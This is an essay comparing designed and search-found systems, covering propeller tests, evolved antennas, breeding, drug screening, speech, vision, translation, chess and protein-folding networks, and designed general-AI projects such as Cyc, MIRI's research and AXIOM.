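In *Experimental research on air propellers*, Durand (1918) set out to give designers measured coefficients. The first batch of 48 models covered every combination of three pitches, two ways of distributing the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines and two cross-sections. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if air were solid. Craftsmen carved each model by hand from sugar pine, three feet across, and the researchers ran it in a wind tunnel to measure its thrust and the twisting force needed to turn it.

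Small models are useful only if their results carry over to full size. Mechanics gives the rule, which for propellers of the same shape is approximately

*T* = ρ *n*² *D*⁴ *f*(*V*/*nD*)

where *T* is the thrust, ρ the density of the air, *n* the number of turns per second, *D* the diameter and *V* the airspeed. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind therefore has the same value of *f* as a nine-foot propeller flying at 120 miles an hour, provided they turn at the same rate. The theory of the day could not supply the curve *f*, so Durand and Lesley had to measure it for each shape. Durand checked the rule on four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, and Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, reports substantially the same coefficients for all four.

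In 1924, Lesley made a harder check by testing five full-sized propellers on an aircraft in Virginia. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, found that the full-sized propellers were close to the models in efficiency, although they produced 6 to 10 per cent more thrust than expected and absorbed correspondingly more power. Painter notes that aircraft engineers used the Stanford data for many years.

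This was trial and error, but Durand kept the results for every propeller, whereas an optimiser like those used to train networks would have kept only the best one. Because the models covered every combination, 24 pairs of them differed only in cross-section, so a designer could see what a curved blade face did when everything else stayed the same. The tests showed designers accurately what each change did, but not why.

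Some trials produced less general knowledge. In 1928, NACA's tests of covers for air-cooled engines led to "cowling No. 10", which cut drag dramatically. But it would not have worked nearly as well on every aircraft, and NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* says few people outside aeronautical engineering understood this.

Even a good theory can mislead a designer. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls testing triangular wings for supersonic flight between 1946 and 1948. A new theory predicted that moving the thickest part of the wing forward would greatly reduce drag. In the wind tunnel, the wing with its ridge forward had more drag than the ordinary wing. The theory left out friction, so Vincenti's team coated both wings with a glycerin mixture that dried faster where the air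 was turbulent. Smooth flow covered about three-quarters of the ordinary wing but only a quarter of the new one, which therefore had more friction. The pressure pattern that was supposed to reduce drag also made the air turbulent.

From cases like these, Vincenti concluded that engineering knowledge grows through variation and selection. Engineers try variations without fully knowing which will work, and as their knowledge improves they replace costly trials with cheaper ones, such as calculations and models. He thought the process looks more orderly in hindsight than it was. Flint's contrast between design and search is therefore too sharp to describe how engineers work, but it fits what they end up with better. Vincenti's team ended up knowing why the prediction had failed, so designers knew to calculate friction as well as pressure.

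### An antenna that nobody drew

NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites carried an antenna found by an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm generates many candidate designs, scores them, keeps the better ones, and alters and combines those to produce new candidates. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the two algorithms the team used, one of which allowed the antenna's arms to branch. The resulting wires looked so odd that an expert would probably not have drawn them. When the mission's requirements changed, the team evolved a new antenna within a few weeks.

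The mission's contractor designed an antenna by hand for the same job, which allowed a rare direct comparison. Lohn and colleagues judged that the two approaches performed comparably. Three copies of the evolved antenna flew between March and June 2006 and were the first evolved hardware in space.

Search had unusual advantages in antenna design. Physicists know the equations that govern antennas, so a simulator could score each candidate without anyone building it. Engineers could then build the winner and measure its signal across the required directions and frequencies. An antenna doesn't meet new kinds of input the way a language model does, so its users can learn most of what they need to know from measurements.

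In an earlier experiment at the University of Sussex, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart, scoring the physical chip rather than a simulation. The circuit worked, but parts with no wired path to the output still affected it, and the circuit did worse when Thompson loaded it into another region of the same chip. The search had produced a circuit that relied on physical effects chip designers normally take care to exclude.

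### Breeding animals and screening drugs

Farmers improved crops and livestock for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Modern breeders can even predict their progress without knowing which genes matter, using the equation

*R* = *h*² *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, *h*² is the share of the variation that comes from genes whose effects simply add up, and *R* is the expected gain in the next generation. If the chosen parents exceed the average by 1,000 litres of milk a year, with the bulls judged by their relatives' yields, and *h*² is 0.3, their daughters should give about 300 litres a year more than average.

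The equation covers only the trait that breeders select for. Between the 1960s and about 2000, Holstein cows in the United States came to produce much more milk but became less fertile, because the two traits are genetically linked and breeders were selecting for milk. Breeders later included fertility in their scores, and fertility stopped declining. They could fix the problem without understanding it, but they first had to notice and measure it.

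Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, compares its proposed method of "intentional design" to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. The analogy is not evidence that the method works. It also implies less understanding than it seems to, since a genetic engineer may change one well-understood gene in a plant that nobody understands as a whole.

Medicine has relied on selection too. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane explained its main action only in 1971. Researchers can look for drugs by testing many compounds on cells or animals and keeping those with the desired effect, or they can choose a target molecule in the body and seek a compound that acts on it. In a 2011 review, David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined small-molecule drugs that were the first of their kind, approved in the United States between 1999 and 2008. They traced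 28 to testing for effects and 17 to starting from a target. The comparison leaves out what each approach cost and how many projects failed, but it shows that researchers could find successful drugs without first understanding the target.

Regulators approve drugs without a full explanation of how they work if clinical trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms. These trials give much weaker guarantees than aircraft certification does. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. Patients accept this partly because they are already ill, and doctors keep watching for rarer harms after approval. AI systems found by search could earn trust in a similar way for uses where occasional failures are tolerable.

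### Whether the record carries over to AI

Durand and Lesley had no adequate theory of propellers, but they knew from mechanics that airspeed, rate of turning and diameter affected performance mainly through one ratio. Mechanics also let them study a propeller apart from the aircraft and expect the results to hold to within about 10 per cent when it was installed. The question for AI is whether perception and language have similar principles.

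Perception has part of such a theory. In a simple camera of focal length *f*, a point at sideways distance *X* and depth *Z* appears at position

*x* = *f* *X*/*Z*

One picture cannot distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away, because doubling both an object's size and its distance leaves its image the same size. With a second camera a known distance to the side, engineers can write a program that calculates depth from the two pictures. But they cannot work out from geometry which arrangements of fur, ears and shadow make a cat.

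Language is harder to study this way. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar permits both readings, and people choose between them by knowing how objects fit inside one another. Other sentences depend on knowledge of money, illness or embarrassment. Linguists can describe a great deal of grammar, but they have no short list of variables that a researcher could change one at a time, as Durand changed the blades, to map how sentences get their meaning. AI researchers do have curves that predict how a network's error falls as they add parameters and data. People can use these curves to train networks, but not to work out what program they could write instead.

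One commenter in the 2020 exchange doubted the comparison with engineering for a related reason, the complexity of brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion connections, whereas a large airliner has a few million parts. But the number of parts is a poor measure of how hard something is to design. The largest chips have more transistors than a brain has neurons, and engineers manage them by repeating a modest number of standard blocks and leaving much of the layout to optimising software. The number of different things a designer has to get right, and whether they can be settled separately, matters more. By that measure, language still looks far harder to handle than a chip, because almost any fact about the world may affect what a sentence means.

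Defenders of design can answer that an aeroplane flies without copying a bird's muscles or feathers, so an AI system need not be as complicated as a brain. They can add that engineers often began work before the theory existed and created much of it themselves. Durand's measurements were useful long before anyone could calculate the values he measured, and Vincenti's team turned a failed prediction into better knowledge within a few years. The lack of a theory of language in 2020 therefore did not prove that people, or AI systems working much faster, could never develop one. These examples are a reason to try design, but they give little idea of how long success would take.

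The record is also weaker evidence about how design compares with search than Flint's list of everyday objects suggests. For most of engineering's history, engineers had no serious alternative to design. Nobody could build a million bridges and keep the ones that stood, and Durand could not have used a computer to try a million propellers. Search became practical only where people could easily run many trials, as they can in a simulator or a dish of cells. In the two cases here where people used both approaches on the same kind of problem, satellite antennas and new drugs, search did at least as well as design. Trials are easy to run in AI too, since a computer can score a network on millions of examples without breaking anything.

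## What happened in speech, vision, translation and board games

Designed systems had a head start of decades over trained networks in recognising speech, labelling photographs, translating text, playing chess and predicting the shapes of proteins, but trained networks have since overtaken them in all five. Researchers usually tested both kinds of system around the time of the changeover, so the size of the gap is known. Both kinds also combined design and learning more than a short history suggests.

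### Speech

In 1971 the US defence research agency, now called DARPA, began funding programs to understand spoken sentences that used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Researchers wrote down what they knew about speech sounds, pronunciation and grammar. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy compiled this knowledge into a single graph of about 15,000 states and looked for the path that best fitted a recording. In the final tests of 1976 it understood about 95% of sentences, more than any other entrant.

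Over the next two decades, statistical methods replaced more of the hand-written knowledge. A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states, each with some probability of producing a given sound and some probability of giving way to the next state. For a recording *A*, the program chooses the sequence of words *W* that maximises

*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound and is estimated from transcribed recordings. The second measures how likely people are to say those words and is estimated from large collections of text. People still chose this division, wrote the pronunciation dictionary, and devised the formulas that reduce each hundredth of a second of sound to a few dozen numbers.

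Neural networks were at first used for only one component, which estimates how well a slice of sound fits each state. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained such a network on 309 hours of telephone conversations. On one standard test, it cut the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) from 23.6% to 16.1%. The older kind of component reached only 17.1%, even when trained on about 2,000 hours.

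Researchers later trained single networks to turn sound into text, without the dictionary or the separate states. In July 2025 Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, which joins a speech network to a language model, led a public ranking with an average error rate of 5.63% on several English tests. Even this system starts with a step that people designed, a formula that splits sound into frequency bands spaced roughly as they are in human hearing.

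### Photographs

Until 2012, programs that labelled photographs usually began with features that people had designed. One of the most popular was SIFT, by the computer scientist David Lowe. It divides the area around a point into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 128 numbers. These numbers change little when the light changes or the camera tilts. A program summarised thousands of these descriptions for each photograph and used search only in the last step, when a simple classifier learned which summaries went with which label.

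The ImageNet challenge tested programs on photographs from 1,000 categories and counted an error when the right label was not among a program's five guesses. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet, with eight layers and 60 million parameters. The winning entry averaged several networks, some of which had trained on extra photographs, and had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best entry that used hand-designed features. A single network trained without the extra photographs still had an error rate of about 18%. Training one took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

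By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 4%, and the organisers ended the challenge in 2017. Researchers have since reduced the need for labels. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images.

SIFT lasted longer in programs that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, which rely heavily on the geometry of cameras. Neural networks have begun to compete there too. VGGT, which researchers at Oxford and Meta presented in 2025, estimates camera positions and depths directly from a set of photographs within seconds.

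### Translation

Early commercial translation programs, such as SYSTRAN, applied dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists had written for each pair of languages. Google used SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007, then switched to a statistical method. Its new program counted how often one phrase translated another in existing documents, and combined those counts with separate scores for word order and fluency. Google had dropped most of the linguists' rules before it adopted neural networks, although engineers still designed the stages of the system.

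In 2016 Google replaced the stages of its statistical translation system with one network trained end-to-end to translate whole sentences. People who knew both languages rated translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the statistical system averaged 4.89, the network 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the network closed nearly 90% of the gap to human translators. From Chinese to English it closed about 60%. The raters saw isolated sentences, mostly simple ones, so the test did not cover the difficulties of translating a long document.

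This was a large improvement, but both systems had learned from translated text. The gap between them is therefore evidence for learning the whole task at once, but we can infer little from it about how the network would have compared with the best rules linguists could have written in 2016.

General-purpose language models have in turn overtaken networks built only for translation. In the Conference on Machine Translation's 2025 competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems for most of the language pairs that human judges evaluated, and the organisers called for harder tests.

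### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and uses a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. According to the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, it also had an evaluation function with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. For example, a pawn in front of a rook normally blocks it, but Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Its makers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

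Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, later had one of the best hand-written evaluation functions. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network as an alternative. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and reuse the rest. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of 60,000 games between the two versions. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting a draw as half a win, its score was

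*s* = (24,193 + 27,264/2) / 60,000 ≈ 0.630

Chess players express such scores as a difference in Elo rating:

400 log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ 93

In another 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, the difference was 89. The comparison is unusually fair because the two versions looked ahead in the same way and had the same time and hardware.

Still, the network learned from evaluations of millions of positions, and for the early networks these came largely from Stockfish itself, looking several moves ahead with the hand-written function. That function was partly a product of trial and error, since the developers had tuned it by playing huge numbers of test games.

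For three years Stockfish kept both its hand-written evaluation function and the neural network. The developers deleted the hand-written function in July 2023 (*Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux*, 2023). It made up about a quarter of the program's code, but removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo points, according to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*. The program had been using it only for positions that one side was clearly winning, where speed mattered more than accuracy. By then the old function was about 250 Elo points behind, according to the project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. At that gap, the network version would score about 81% against it. Part of that lead arose because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written version in 2020.

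Chess knowledge has since returned in the inputs to Stockfish's network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, later that year, added inputs for pairs of pawns. According to the release notes, version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor and version 19 gained up to 44 more. Both releases included other changes, so the new inputs may account for only part of the gains. People used their understanding of chess to choose these inputs, but training determines how much each one counts. The training data now comes from Leela Chess Zero, another network-based program, which has evaluated hundreds of billions of positions.

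In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a developer of the related program ShashChess objected to the change, calling the network a black box. The old function was weaker, but it had about a dozen factors that matched the way people think about chess, and a player could turn each one on or off.

### Sutton's argument from falling costs

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from chess, Go, speech and vision that general methods that make use of computation eventually win by a large margin. His premise is that the price of computing falls exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much computing after 20 years (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

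Few research projects last long enough to benefit much from cheaper computing. Over three years the same budget buys less than three times as much computing, so researchers can often improve a system faster by adding their own knowledge of the subject. Sutton grants that this always helps at first, but he argues that progress then levels off and that the added knowledge makes the system more complicated and harder to scale up. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for making discoveries and leave out what people already know.

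Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning. By search he partly means looking ahead through possible moves, as Deep Blue did using a procedure that people designed. In Flint's terms, Deep Blue was mostly a designed program, and its success showed that a design that could use a great deal of computing power beat designs that relied more on chess knowledge. Harpy also combined hand-written knowledge with a thorough search for the best path. Search in Flint's sense did not take over chess evaluation until about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. Sutton's early cases therefore support using computation, but they don't show that trained networks are better than designed programs.

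The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere in these systems rather than disappeared. His main example was convolution, the arrangement of units in networks such as AlexNet. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, or about 35,000 in all, and applies them at 3,025 positions. If each position had its own filters, the layer would need about 105 million weights and would have to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately at each position.

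Later work partly supports each of them. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and has much less of this structure built in. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. Convolution therefore substituted for data, as Sutton would expect, but it was valuable to anyone without that much data. Meta still offers small convolutional versions of DINOv3 for devices with little computing power.

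Brooks also counted assembling and labelling training data as a way of building knowledge in. Labelling ImageNet took nearly 50,000 paid workers. That is a lot of human effort, but the workers did not have to know how people recognise cats, as the designer of a cat detector would.

His other objection was that computing was no longer getting cheaper so quickly. Nielsen agreed that the trend would slow, but expected specialised chips and larger budgets to make up for it for several decades. Since 2019, companies have greatly increased the computation they use for their largest models, which fits that forecast. Part of the increase came from spending far more money, which Sutton's premise about falling prices does not cover.

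Nielsen's own criticism was that "ultimately" is too vague to guide anyone. He guessed, without claiming evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program like AlphaZero on the computers of 1997, because combining chess knowledge with computation was the best approach at the time. He also pointed out that nobody trains a network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. Another of his examples is factoring, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give a large one. Trying every divisor of a 129-digit number could take about 10⁶⁴ divisions, more than any foreseeable computer could perform, but volunteers factored such a number in 1994 using a method designed by mathematicians.

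Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thought the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain most of these cases. It would also explain why people still design pocket calculators, since arithmetic is well understood and easy to express mathematically.

Sutton picked his examples after the results were in, which makes the pattern look more regular than it was. A list from 2019 could also have included weather forecasting, where programs based on physics were still ahead. The budgets were also unequal, though not always in favour of search. Google had far more text and hardware for translation than most rival groups. But three people built AlexNet, whereas hundreds of researchers had spent years refining visual features.

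People built every designed system in these histories, a further limit that matters more for the question Christiano raised. Human designers fell behind as computers improved, but the record includes no case in which a computer did the designing, so it can't show whether design by computers would also have lost to search.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the chain is a good test of Sutton's argument because biologists knew so much that could be built into a program. DeepTech深科技's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) describes the older methods, in which researchers either modified the known structure of a similar protein or used approximate physics to look for the shape with the lowest energy. In the 2010s they added evidence from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in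 one often requires a compensating mutation in the other. A program can therefore line up the sequences of many related proteins, find positions that tend to change together, and infer that they are close in the folded protein.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used this evidence inside a network that its makers had shaped around the problem. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. If *d* is the distance between two of them, then for any three positions *i*, *j* and *k*

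*d*ᵢⱼ ≤ *d*ᵢₖ + *d*ₖⱼ

The network therefore updates each pair using pairs that complete a triangle with it. Nobody programmed the inequality, but this arrangement makes it easier for the network to learn. The updates also require a lot of computation, because a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 ordered pairs and 27 million ordered triples. Another part of the network guarantees that rotating a protein does not change the prediction.

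In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a competition in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that John Moult, who co-founded CASP, called the problem "largely solved". The runner-up also used neural networks and evolutionary evidence, so the result does not simply show that search beats design. AlphaFold 2 learned more of the task end-to-end than its rivals did, but its makers also built in a great deal of knowledge about proteins.

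Researchers have since removed some of that structure. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, replaced the part that handled rotation with a general-purpose transformer, the kind of network used in language models, but kept the pairs and triangles. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, warns that without the built-in geometry such a model may generalise poorly when trained on too little data. ByteDance therefore trained its model on 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as it had from experiments. AlphaFold 2's network had predicted nearly all of the structures that did not come from experiments.

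Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went further, building a three-billion-parameter model from standard transformer blocks. The model has no table of pairs and no triangle updates. Nothing in its design guarantees that it treats rotated structures consistently, so the team trained it on randomly rotated examples. It gets its description of each sequence from a separate language model trained on a large collection of protein sequences, rather than from an alignment of related proteins.

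The team compared models by GDT-TS, a score that averages the shares of the chain within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position. A perfect prediction scores 1. ESMFold, an earlier model from Meta, has a design between those of the other two.

| Model | Lines up related proteins | Uses pairs and triangles | Score on CAMEO22 | Score on CASP14 (harder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.844 | 0.783 |
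| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.826 | 0.622 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.802 | 0.639 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.746 | 0.513 |

On the harder proteins, ESMFold, which does not align related sequences, did much worse than AlphaFold 2. The largest SimpleFold model did slightly better than ESMFold, even though it has no triangle updates. This suggests that the evolutionary evidence from related sequences was harder to replace than the special architecture, though the comparison is rough because the models also differ in size, training method and data.

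*Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) found that disabling the table of pairs or both kinds of triangle step in OpenFold, a public reproduction of AlphaFold 2, changed the results sharply. This seems to conflict with SimpleFold's results. But OpenFold had learned to rely on those parts, while SimpleFold learned without them from the start, so SimpleFold is better evidence about whether they are necessary.

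SimpleFold also relies more on its predecessors than its architecture suggests. Apple's team trained the largest version on about 160,000 experimental structures and more than eight million predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The results therefore don't show how well a plain transformer would have done in 2020, before anyone could generate so many examples. SimpleFold also retains some built-in knowledge about proteins. It groups atoms by amino acid, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies each amino acid's local shape.

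In 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, which draws on a language model trained on 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub's *ESMFold2* reports that the system matches or beats AlphaFold 3 on several tests, including tests on antibodies bound to their targets. Latent Space's *ESMFold2* presents this as an example of the bitter lesson in biology, with plain transformers beating specialised models. But the plain transformer is only part of the system. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* lists a language model of up to 80 layers and a separate 48-layer network that predicts the structure. Biohub also used structures from AlphaFold's database in training and lets users supply related sequences for difficult proteins.

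Other researchers continue to build on AlphaFold's design. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, published in November 2026, describes a model that uses AlphaFold's pairs and triangles. At the CASP competition that ended the same month, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their results. People designed that arrangement, although the prediction programs are learned.

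Accurate predictions do not mean that the networks have learned the physics. DeepTech深科技 describes a 2025 experiment on a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. The researchers changed the protein's sequence to remove the parts that grip ATP, and then to nearly fill the pocket with bulky amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still tended to put ATP in its usual place. A program designed from physics could have rejected ATP because it no longer fitted, but for decades such programs could not predict most proteins' shapes accurately.

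## Research programmes that tried to build general AI by design

The designed programs for speech, chess and translation each did one job, but a much smaller group of researchers has tried to build general intelligence out of parts people understand. The largest attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He worked on it for 40 years, until his death, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023).

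### Cyc and its hand-written common sense

Lenat thought computers could not read because writers leave out whatever everyone already knows. Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that statistics could not settle what a pronoun means in sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. He also argued that a program could not learn the missing knowledge by reading, since it needed that knowledge to read. He planned for people to enter about a million rules by hand, which the program would use from the mid-1990s to learn the rest from text.

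Cyc's staff found rules by looking through random passages for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The wet head must be the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would generalize this to "animals have heads", check it for exceptions, and write it in a logical language. General rules saved typing, since a single rule about the biological family tree could replace the on the order of a hundred million statements needed to tell 10,000 kinds of living things apart.

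In simplified notation, the rule that people love their children is

∀*x* ∀*y* (Person(*x*) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*) → loves(*x*, *y*))

Suppose someone asks Cyc whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and combines statements, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. The daughter is the person's child, so the person loves her. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, and a first step is a significant accomplishment. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and happy people smile. The person is therefore smiling, which contradicts the assumption. If a user asks why, Cyc shows these steps and the origin of every rule.

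Most of Cyc's rules are only usually true, so a chain of them is less reliable than any single rule. If six rules each held 95% of the time, independently, all six would hold about 74% of the time. A hundred steps at 99% each would all hold about 37% of the time. Cyc compares arguments for and against a conclusion rather than calculating these odds. Lenat stopped using numerical certainties because nobody knew the real numbers and dozens of people would have been making them up.

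Lenat's team originally planned to use one language that could express anything people say, and one general method for drawing conclusions from it. The general method was far too slow, so they wrote faster special-purpose reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. They had 20 of these by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat eventually noticed that the general method had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off.

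Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, counts more than 25 million rules and facts and 1.5 million concepts. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that the project took a total of $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The labour comes to about four million hours, or ten minutes per rule or fact. If each rule or fact takes 60 characters, the collection would take up about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 1% of what a network with a trillion parameters could store at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. This comparison understates Cyc's knowledge a little, because one general rule can replace many facts.

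Cyc has had some commercial use. In 2016 its backers were offering it to hospitals and banks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that people who sit together know each other. Cycorp's web page *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* now advertises software for hospital billing, disputed insurance claims and staffing.

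Cyc never reached the stage where it would learn by itself. It is hard to say how well the rest worked, because Cycorp did not enter Cyc in the public tests that other researchers use. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may be why Cyc had so little influence. Lenat's central prediction was wrong, since language models trained on text now routinely work out what "its" means in sentences like the one about the horse and the barn. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two kinds of system so that each could check the other's conclusions.

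### MIRI's search for a theory

In June 2020 Flint defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's hope of building AI without relying on search. Six months later the institute gave up on its main attempt.

MIRI had begun with theory. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who sees every consequence of what it knows, so it can't represent a real reasoner's uncertainty about whether some distant digit of π is a 7. In 2016 MIRI researchers proposed treating probabilities for such claims as prices in a betting market, which are reasonable if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the result an interesting hint about how AI systems might reason, well short of a full answer.

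The same update describes a more practical programme, begun in 2017. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with a new basis for optimisation that people could understand from the start. MIRI did not try to match the speed or efficiency of machine learning, and warned that its algorithms would not soon perform tasks such as sorting pictures of cats. It also kept the technical details secret, so outsiders could not test the work.

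According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the institute spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 on all its work. DeepMind spent roughly £780 million that year, more than 100 times as much. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a mistaken theory.

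MIRI has since turned to persuading governments to halt frontier AI development. MIRI (2024) judged that research on making AI safe had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". One commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought this was premature, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them with nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether. The comparison is a fair warning against giving up, but it is not evidence that a breakthrough is near.

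### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed a compromise in February 2023. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of its founders, wanted to build systems that reason roughly as people do, in steps that people can follow. They called this cognitive emulation. Language models would do some of the steps, but each would have a narrow job with known limits, and engineers would try to keep the unexplained part (which Leahy and Alfour called "magic") as small as possible. A system built this way should also make mistakes of a kind that people recognise.

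In Flint's terms, the structure would be designed and some of the components found by search. How well people could understand the system would then depend on how much of the thinking happens inside the components. If a plan depends on one inspired guess by a language model, a record of the other steps explains little. Conjecture published a roadmap for "cognitive software" in late 2024, but it included no benchmark results that would show how much the structure reduces performance.

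### Learning games from objects

Newer projects have made smaller claims and tested them. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the company Verses that learns to play video games without a neural network. Its makers built in the assumption that a scene consists of objects that move in simple ways and occasionally affect one another.

AXIOM breaks each frame into coloured blobs and sorts them into types by colour and shape. It then describes their movement with a shared list of rules of the form

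*x*ₜ₊₁ = *D* *x*ₜ + *b*

where *x* holds an object's position and other properties, and each choice of *D* and *b* is one way of moving, such as falling. Another part of the program learns when each rule applies, using clues such as the distance to the nearest object, and what tends to bring a reward. If nothing on a list fits a new observation well enough, the program adds an entry. Every 500 frames it tries to merge entries. For example, it can combine several separate losses, each with the ball at a different spot along the bottom of the screen, into a general rule that the bottom is bad. To choose a move, it simulates possible futures and prefers those that promise reward or new information.

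The researchers compared AXIOM with two systems that use neural networks, each limited to 10,000 environment steps. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it, while BBF learns the value of actions directly. The table shows total reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | −1 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −48 |
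| Drive | −49 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −96 |

AXIOM beat DreamerV3 on seven games, tied on one and lost on two. The paper says AXIOM did at least as well on all ten, but its own averages contradict this. AXIOM's lead on Impact is small compared with the variation between runs, but its leads on Gold and Hunt are very large. Merging accounts for much of those two leads. Without it, AXIOM's score fell to 45 on Gold and 48 on Hunt. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and people can interpret many of AXIOM's parameters as positions, colours and movements.

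The test suited AXIOM. Heins and colleagues designed both AXIOM and the games, which used plain single-colour shapes, and 10,000 steps is a tenth of what the usual low-data test on Atari games allows. The networks had to learn what an object is in that time, whereas AXIOM had the concept built in. As with convolution, built-in knowledge took the place of data. In games where the networks seemed no better than random play, they improved with longer training. The researchers did not test AXIOM on Atari or Minecraft, and they list its reliance on human-supplied assumptions about objects as a limitation. They think harder games will need a way to discover such assumptions automatically.

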